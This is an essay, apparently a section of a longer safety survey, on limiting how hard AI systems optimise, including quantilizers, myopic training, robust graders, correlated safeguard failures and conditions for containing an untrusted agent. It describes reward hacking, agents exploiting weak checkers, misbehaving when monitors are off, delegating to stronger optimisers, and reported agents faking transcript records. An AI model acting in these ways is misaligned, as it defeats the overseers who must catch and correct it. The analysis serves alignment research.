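Khalaf and colleagues looked for the best stopping point in best-of-n sampling. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, average true reward changes direction at most once as the number of candidates grows, so a developer who sees it rise and then fall has no reason to try more. Their program, HedgeTune, uses this result to find the peak, and it did better than ordinary best-of-n sampling in their experiments. HedgeTune needs true-reward scores for a sample of answers, so it helps only where someone can judge quality accurately at least some of the time.

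A softer kind of selection, with a tunable λ, picks each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score). It protects less well than a quantilizer against a single absurd score. Suppose one of 100 candidates is the flawed option, with a score of 10. With λ at 1, the system picks it about 99% of the time. Lowering λ to 0.2 reduces that to about 7%, but ordinary choices then improve by only about 0.2 on average. A quantilizer uses only the ranking, so if a score of 5 is enough to put an option first, a score of 10 doesn't make it any more likely to be picked.

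*From Curiosity to Caution* instead subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that looks unlike the model's usual answers. This works if exploits look unusual and good answers do not. The penalty would probably miss an exploit that looks like ordinary work, such as a polite message asking a customer to wait ten days.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is sceptical about weakening optimisation in general. It argues that this restricts all of an agent's planning, good and bad, and does not expect the safety benefit to justify the restriction. It is more favourable to shortening the period over which an agent optimises. In *myopic* training, developers never adjust an agent's early steps in response to later results. For example, if an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program and is rewarded when it passes, ordinary training encourages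 the agent to write easy tests. Myopic training does not, because a later pass cannot reinforce the choice of tests. Instead, the agent is rewarded for writing good tests through a reviewer's approval. The document cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which combining myopic training with such approval avoided this kind of multi-step reward hacking in language-model agents. The method does not stop an agent from exploiting a flaw within a single step.

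### Where would a trusted base distribution come from?

*Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. The choice is probably safe, even though nobody has inspected the apples. But the comparison doesn't explain where a trustworthy heap would come from.

The retailer has one if it kept good records of its clerks' work. A company that wants an AI system to design a new drug or run a power grid in a new way has no such record, and what people did in the past may not be a good guide to what is safe. Asking a model to predict what a person would do may not help either, because a very accurate prediction might give nearly all the probability to one action and leave little to choose from.

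A commenter in the online discussion *explained simply quantilizers* raises another problem with the example of children who earn points for trying new foods and argue that a trivial change makes an old food new. A capable system could similarly generate thousands of variants of one dangerous action until they filled the top fraction. Fixing the distribution in advance from human records prevents this, because the variants would have to share the probability that people gave the original action. The problem remains if the system generates its own list of options.

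The same commenter suggests sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles instead of from the top. In the worked example, this would exclude every flawed option and give an expected true value of 1.3, compared with 1.7 for the top 10%. This method helps only when the flawed options rank above the 95th percentile. If an exploit raises an action's score just enough to place the action within the sampled range, the exploit may become ten times as common.

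### Small risks add up over many decisions

The bound applies to a single choice. With q at 1%, the agent in the example has a 63% chance of choosing at least one flawed option in 100 decisions. Over 10,000 decisions it would choose about 100 flawed options, compared with one under the base distribution. The retailer can accept this error rate if each mistake is a wrong refund, because the average result is still good, but not if one of the mistakes might kill a customer.

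The problem is worse when the agent takes a sequence of steps. If it chooses each of ten steps from the top 10%, some sequences could become up to 10 billion times as common as they were among clerks. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Designers can avoid this multiplication by having the agent choose a whole conversation from the top 10% of recorded conversations, which applies the factor of ten only once. The agent then improves on the clerks much less, because it is limited to the kinds of conversation already found in their best tenth.

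### Competitors and stronger tools

A company that limits its own system may lose business to one that doesn't. In the worked example, a rival that searches 10,000 options has an expected proxy score of 7.7, while a quantilizer with q at 1% has 2.7. The rival's true value is −4.9 and the quantilizer's is 2.5, but investors who see only the proxy would prefer the rival. This competitive pressure is weaker where customers can judge the results themselves or a regulator imposes the same limit on everyone.

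The system might also get around the limit by building or calling a stronger optimiser. This is a standard objection to systems that aim for a good-enough result, since handing the job to a maximiser is an effective way to get one. MIRI replies that a quantilizer can avoid this if delegating to a maximiser is very unlikely under the base distribution. That reply is weaker than it was in 2015, because office workers now routinely hand tasks to AI agents. If one in 500 of the clerks' recorded actions is to ask a powerful agent for the best plan, and those actions score highest, a quantilizer with q at 1% would ask the agent 20% of the time.

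A limit can also fail, though less dramatically, when it covers only one of several ways people optimise a system. Wahi sets separate budgets for training, selection among outputs and prompt revision. A retailer might let its agent consider only ten replies to each complaint, but then try 100 versions of the agent's instructions and keep the one that earns the most points. The limit of ten doesn't restrict that second search. A bad instruction then affects every later complaint, although the retailer can inspect the text and restore an earlier version.

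### Outside agents choose how hard to search

All these methods change the system or the way someone trains and runs it. The retailer can apply them to its own complaints agent, but not to customers' agents that look for weaknesses in its refund policy. California's grid operator could not have told JPMorgan to choose its bids at random from the top 10%, and Balancer had no way to make its attacker stop early. Testing at low pressure also reveals less about outsiders. *Embedded Agency* points out that adversaries may not start manipulating a measure until the tests are over.

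A designer can slow outsiders' searches for exploits by limiting how many claims each account may submit, or by charging for each attempt. Such limits fail if agents can open new accounts, or if they can study a copy of the rules and test exploits in private.

Outsiders can together optimise strongly even if each one searches gently. Suppose 1,000 operators each run an agent that quantilizes at 1% in the worked example. About ten of the agents choose a flawed option, and those ten score highest. If investors fund the ten top-scoring operators, they fund almost exactly those whose agents chose a flawed option.

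## How exact must the environment be if the system's values cannot be relied on?

When an agent's values cannot be relied on and nobody can limit how hard it optimises, only its environment restrains it. Researchers disagree about how exact that environment must be. Some want a design that would hold however hard the agent optimises. Others reply that human institutions work with rough rules, and that AI systems might too.

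### Designs that work at only one level of ability

Garrabrant (2018), in *Robustness to Scale*, asks whether a design would still work, or at least fail gracefully, if the abilities of the system changed. He describes three kinds of robustness:

- *Scaling up*: the design does not depend on the system being too weak to cause trouble. Designers can test this by imagining that the system fully maximises whatever it is optimising for.
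- *Scaling down*: the design does not depend on the system being very capable.
- *Relative scale*: the design does not depend on its parts being about equally capable.

One of his examples of a failure to scale up closely resembles alignment by environment. Developers give a system an incentive to do one thing, then add restrictions so that the best way to do it also produces a side effect they want. A more capable version finds a way round the restrictions, and the side effect disappears. At the complaints desk, the incentive is to close tickets and the side effect is that customers' problems get fixed.

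Garrabrant's example for scaling down is a system that predicts what people would approve of and acts on those predictions. If it bases predictions on other predictions, small mistakes can multiply until it pursues a nearly random goal. Penalties have a similar weakness, because they deter an agent only if it can work out what will trigger them.

Relative scale matters when one part of a system proposes plans and another checks them for faults. If the proposer becomes much stronger than the checker, it may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, commented that robustness to relative scale seems less fundamental, because there is often no reason to expect the parts to differ much in power, especially when developers train them in the same way. But the retailer might install a new model every few months while the same human supervisor still reads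 one ticket in every hundred.

Garrabrant worries about any proposal that is not strongly robust to scale, because he expects capabilities to grow a lot, perhaps quickly. He accepts that this standard is very hard to meet. Developers may have to depend on less robust systems, and should then be careful not to push them too far.

### Removing assumptions instead of blocking attacks

The *security mindset* is computer security specialists' term for the habit of looking for ways a system could go wrong. In a passage quoted in *Security Mindset*, the security expert Bruce Schneier illustrates it with SmartWater, a liquid that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership. His first thought was to paint it on somebody else's valuables and call the police.

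Yudkowsky develops the idea in a fictional dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). Suppose a program accepts inputs of one kilobyte, of which there are about 10²⁴⁰⁰, and 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. A tester trying a billion random inputs a second would not see a failure before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program might find a bad input on purpose.

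In the dialogue, "ordinary paranoia" means imagining attacks and blocking each one. Someone with the security mindset also looks for assumptions the design could do without. A programmer who fears that someone will steal a file of passwords might hide the file or encrypt it. Either way, the computer can recover the passwords, so an attacker might trick it into doing so. A better design stores only a scrambled version of each password, which the computer can compare with a scrambled login attempt but cannot feasibly unscramble. This design no longer relies on the assumption that nobody can read the file.

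Similarly, the retailer could pay a separate company to phone customers and calculate the complaints agent's points from their answers, rather than add more locks to the points table. The agent would then gain nothing by editing the table.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to the speed of AI progress. Operators who watch a system and press a stop button assume they can react in time. He would instead have the system suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for approval. As long as the suspension works, this should be safe whether the improvement takes a month or a millisecond.

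However, his argument does not support relying on an exact framework alone. He says developers should never run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded and then count on their defences to make it fail. Developers do this when they put a framework around an agent that is looking for exploits, so he recommends building a different agent.

The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, argues that developers cannot add robustness at the end. For a new kind of system, it suggests that they allow at least 50% more development time or two extra years, whichever is less, and expect to give up many features.

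### Selection finds errors that nobody was looking for

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues that better intentions do not remove the need for an exact objective. He gives the example of a company that chooses its managers by testing them. Some candidates game the tests, but even if all of them became honest, the company would still favour those who happened to behave in ways that the tests overrate.

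Suppose 200 of 1,000 candidates game the tests deliberately, and another ten have an innocent habit that inflates their scores just as much. If the company promotes the top 50, all 50 come from these 210. If the 200 become honest, the ten with the habit still finish at the top and take a fifth of the posts.

Training selects among possible versions of a model in much the same way. Many researchers worry that it will produce an *inner optimiser*, a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. Wentworth argues that if such a model could score well by exploiting the reward, a model with no goal could score equally well by doing the same things, so developers need a reward that is secure against such exploitation even if training never produces an inner optimiser.

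The example also shows that good intentions still help, since honesty cut the share of undeserved promotions from 100% to 20%. Wentworth accepts that removing deliberate exploitation helps when most exploitation is deliberate and the selection process does not examine every possibility. He also thinks clever incentives alone would probably fail to align AI systems whose goals nobody can inspect, unless researchers first develop a full theory of alignment and human values.

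### People restrain one another with rough rules

Garrabrant claims that strong optimisation calls for a mathematician's precision. Commenting on this claim in *Alignment Newsletter #13*, Rohin Shah (2018) observed that people keep one another in check fairly well without deeply understanding how people work. He wondered whether society could preserve this balance step by step as AI systems become more powerful. He did not expect this to work for a superintelligence vastly smarter than humans, and said he was confused on the point.

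Rob Bensinger, who then worked at MIRI, replied that securing software against people takes the same kind of approach as securing it against a superintelligence. He thought the main difference was that failures usually do less harm when the attackers are people. Shah agreed, but still thought the AI systems people deploy would probably not behave like a single agent optimising for particular preferences.

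Bensinger's explanation fits California's electricity market and the English health service, which kept running for years with large design errors. It also suggests that a step-by-step approach would need people to be able to notice and reverse failures. If people have a 95% chance of keeping control each time they introduce a more powerful generation of systems, and the first failure is final, they have only about a 60% chance of keeping control through ten generations. If they can notice a failure and go back to the previous generation, they lose time and suffer some damage, but they can try again.

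### Security that rests on cost

Practical security seldom rests on proof. *The Security Mindset and Threat Modeling*, a course outline, starts from the premise that perfect security does not exist, so security means analysing risks. Engineers usually try to make an attack physically difficult or more expensive than it is worth.

Someone guessing a random password of 12 letters and digits at a trillion guesses a second would need about 100 years to try every possibility. An attacker a thousand times faster would need 37 days, but adding two characters to the password would raise that to nearly 400 years. An imperfect password is therefore enough if the defender lengthens it as attackers get faster.

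Firms make similar judgements about fraud. In the online discussion of *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, one commenter suggests that many companies are not making a strategic mistake by refusing the elaborate precautions that security experts want. Fraud is a small fraction of these companies' costs each year and would endanger them only if it grew a hundredfold, which they consider unlikely.

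The dialogue partly agrees, accepting that developers can fix bugs as they appear if a product handles no money or valuable data, is not connected to the internet, has too few users for one to turn hostile, and cannot injure anyone. For a company whose drones buy and sell goods, the dialogue's questions are whether each day's possible losses are small enough to repay and whether staff check paper receipts daily. On both sides, the required standard therefore depends on how much harm a failure could do.

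The comparison with passwords is limited because nobody can calculate how long an agent will need to find an unknown exploit, as they can for guessing a password. Similarly, a company that has lost little to human fraudsters doesn't know how much it would lose to thousands of capable agents.

### Tools that human institutions lack

Designers of AI systems have advantages over people who write laws. They can choose everything a system experiences in training, run as many copies as they want, and replay events to find out what the system did. Wentworth makes this point himself when he questions the comparison with human institutions. He adds that human rules are often bad because the people who choose them do not want better ones, as with some voting systems.

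These tools could make testing much more thorough. The retailer could run 10,000 copies of the complaints agent through the same difficult complaint and change one detail each time, which it could never do with a clerk. But copies share their blind spots, so 10,000 runs of one model may reveal less than a few runs of several different models. Replay helps only if the records are complete, and some of OpenAI's agents put faked commands and results in their transcripts.

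### Does anyone need a grader that no plan can fool?

Many proposals for AI alignment have one part of a system suggest plans and another part, a grader, score them. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard*, the AI researcher Alex Turner objects to designs that need a grader no plan can fool, and calls such robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". An agent that cares only about a grader's estimate of how many diamonds a plan will produce, and not about the diamonds themselves, has a reason to look for plans that the grader overrates.

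Turner would rather train an agent to care about the outcome itself. Suppose an agent that handles complaints wants customers' problems fixed but has a slightly wrong idea of what counts as fixed. It will make some mistakes, but it has no reason to look for ways to fool itself, because a fooled agent would fix fewer problems.

This avoids the search for errors in the grader, but developers still have to instil the right values. If the retailer rewards the agent whenever customers say thank you, the agent may come to want thanks and pursue them as hard as another agent pursues points. A grader does not have to be perfect, since an error does no harm if the agent cannot find it.

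A designer who can't rely on the system's values at all can't use Turner's proposal. If the designer can rely on them partly, the proposal is still useful because it shows how much even imperfect values could help.

### How much can partly reliable values contribute?

If an agent does not look for exploits, it meets the framework's errors only by accident, so the average error is what matters. Suppose ordinary mistakes cost the retailer 2p per ticket on average, while the worst exploit costs £50. If the agent looks for exploits on a share s of its tickets and always finds the worst one, the expected loss per ticket is

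(1 − s) × £0.02 + s × £50

| How often the agent looks for exploits | Expected loss per ticket |
|---|---|
| Never | 2p |
| One ticket in 2,500 | 4p |
| One ticket in 100 | 52p |
| Every ticket | £50 |

The retailer can tolerate the £50 error if the agent almost never looks for it. To be 95% confident that the agent looks for the error on fewer than one ticket in 2,500, the retailer would have to examine about 7,500 tickets and find no attempts. The agent would also have to behave the same way when nobody was examining it.

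The advantage shrinks if the retailer uses the same framework to select or train agents, because selection can favour agents that exploit the framework by accident. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes a related point about helper models that assist or check a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper whose output supplies its training signal than one whose output has little to do with what the main system is optimising for.

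The retailer should therefore keep some of its checks out of training. Even then, using a check repeatedly can select for bad models that pass it. Suppose a check misses 5% of bad models, and every model the retailer trains is bad. If the retailer discards each model that fails and trains another, it has a 64% chance of accepting a bad one within 20 attempts.

The calculation also shows how rarely the agent must attempt dangerous actions, given the share that the framework blocks. Suppose the agent handles a million tickets a year, and the retailer will accept at most one serious injury in ten years, or one in 10 million tickets. If the framework blocks 99% of dangerous actions, the agent can attempt one on at most one ticket in 100,000. If the framework blocks 99.9%, the limit is one in 10,000.

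Those figures apply only if the agent's attempts resemble the ones used to measure the framework. An agent that can tell which actions will get through may attempt only those. The framework then blocks nothing, and the agent's values have to meet the standard of one in 10 million on their own.

### Two safeguards can fail together

Suppose two safeguards each fail 1% of the time. It is tempting to multiply the two figures and conclude that both will fail only once in 10,000 cases. The correct formula is

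P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

and the last term may be much larger than 1%.

| Chance that the second fails when the first has failed | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent failures) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

The dialogue published by MIRI gives the example of an encrypted password file whose keys are hidden in seven places. If an attacker had an independent 10% chance of finding each key, the chance of finding all seven would be one in 10 million. But an attacker who has found two keys has probably discovered a way to read the disk directly, which would also reveal the other five. Each extra hiding place also adds code, which may contain the bug that exposes the disk. Yudkowsky accepts that backup defences are useful if they don't add such weaknesses, but he wants at least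 one defence that should be enough by itself.

An agent's values and its framework can fail together for several reasons. If the same faulty reward shaped both the agent and an AI monitor, the monitor may approve of what the agent has learned to do. An agent that wants to break the rules may also choose to do so when the monitor is switched off. Two safeguards can also depend on the same component. For example, OpenAI's agents used the same software store to reach the internet and to contact one another.

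Safeguards of different kinds are less likely to fail for the same reason. A bank's limit on daily payments, for instance, does not depend on how the retailer trained its agent. Designers should still test for independence by trying the second safeguard on cases that got past the first. To be 95% confident that the second stops at least 99% of them, they need to see it stop about 300 such cases without a failure. If the first safeguard misses 1% of attempts, they will need about 30,000 attempts to collect that many.

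### When would an environment alone be enough?

If designers know nothing about what an agent wants, they can't count on any reward or penalty to influence it, and the framework has to keep losses acceptable however the agent behaves. It would do so if all these conditions held:

1. The agent can affect the world only through a written list of actions, and a separate system that it cannot change enforces the list. Testers check this by giving copies of the agent, and the strongest other models available, full details of the design and more time than the agent will have in use. The condition fails if any of them finds another route.
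2. The largest possible loss is one that the owner has agreed to accept. The owner calculates it by assuming that every copy of the agent does as much damage as the limits allow until the next inspection.
3. The owner can repair any harm that the permitted actions could cause, separately or in combination. Specialists list the worst outcomes, and staff practise reversing each one within a set time and budget.
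4. Inspectors notice losses before the total exceeds the agreed amount, using records that the agent cannot alter. Staff plant losses without warning and time how long the inspectors take to find them.
5. Inspectors can tell good work from bad. Staff give them a mixture of both, including bad work from a capable model that earned rewards for deceiving inspectors.
6. The agent's useful work is worth more than the inspections, the restrictions and the remaining losses cost. The owner compares results with and without the agent over the same period.
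7. The owner has repeated all these checks since the last change to the model, its tools, the number of copies or the rules. A dated record shows whether this is true.

No test can prove that the agent has no other route to the outside world, so the testers need to search harder for one than anything the framework will face. The other conditions limit the damage only from permitted actions, not from a route that nobody knew about.

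The complaints desk could meet most of these conditions if the bank enforced the limit on refunds. But it would still fail the condition about repair if the agent could tell a customer that a leaking heater was safe. To prevent that, the retailer could use the product number on the order to send every complaint about a gas appliance to a person, so that the routing did not depend on the agent's reading of the complaint. An agent with direct control of a power grid would be much harder to contain this way, because cutting off a hospital's electricity can kill people before anyone can restore it.
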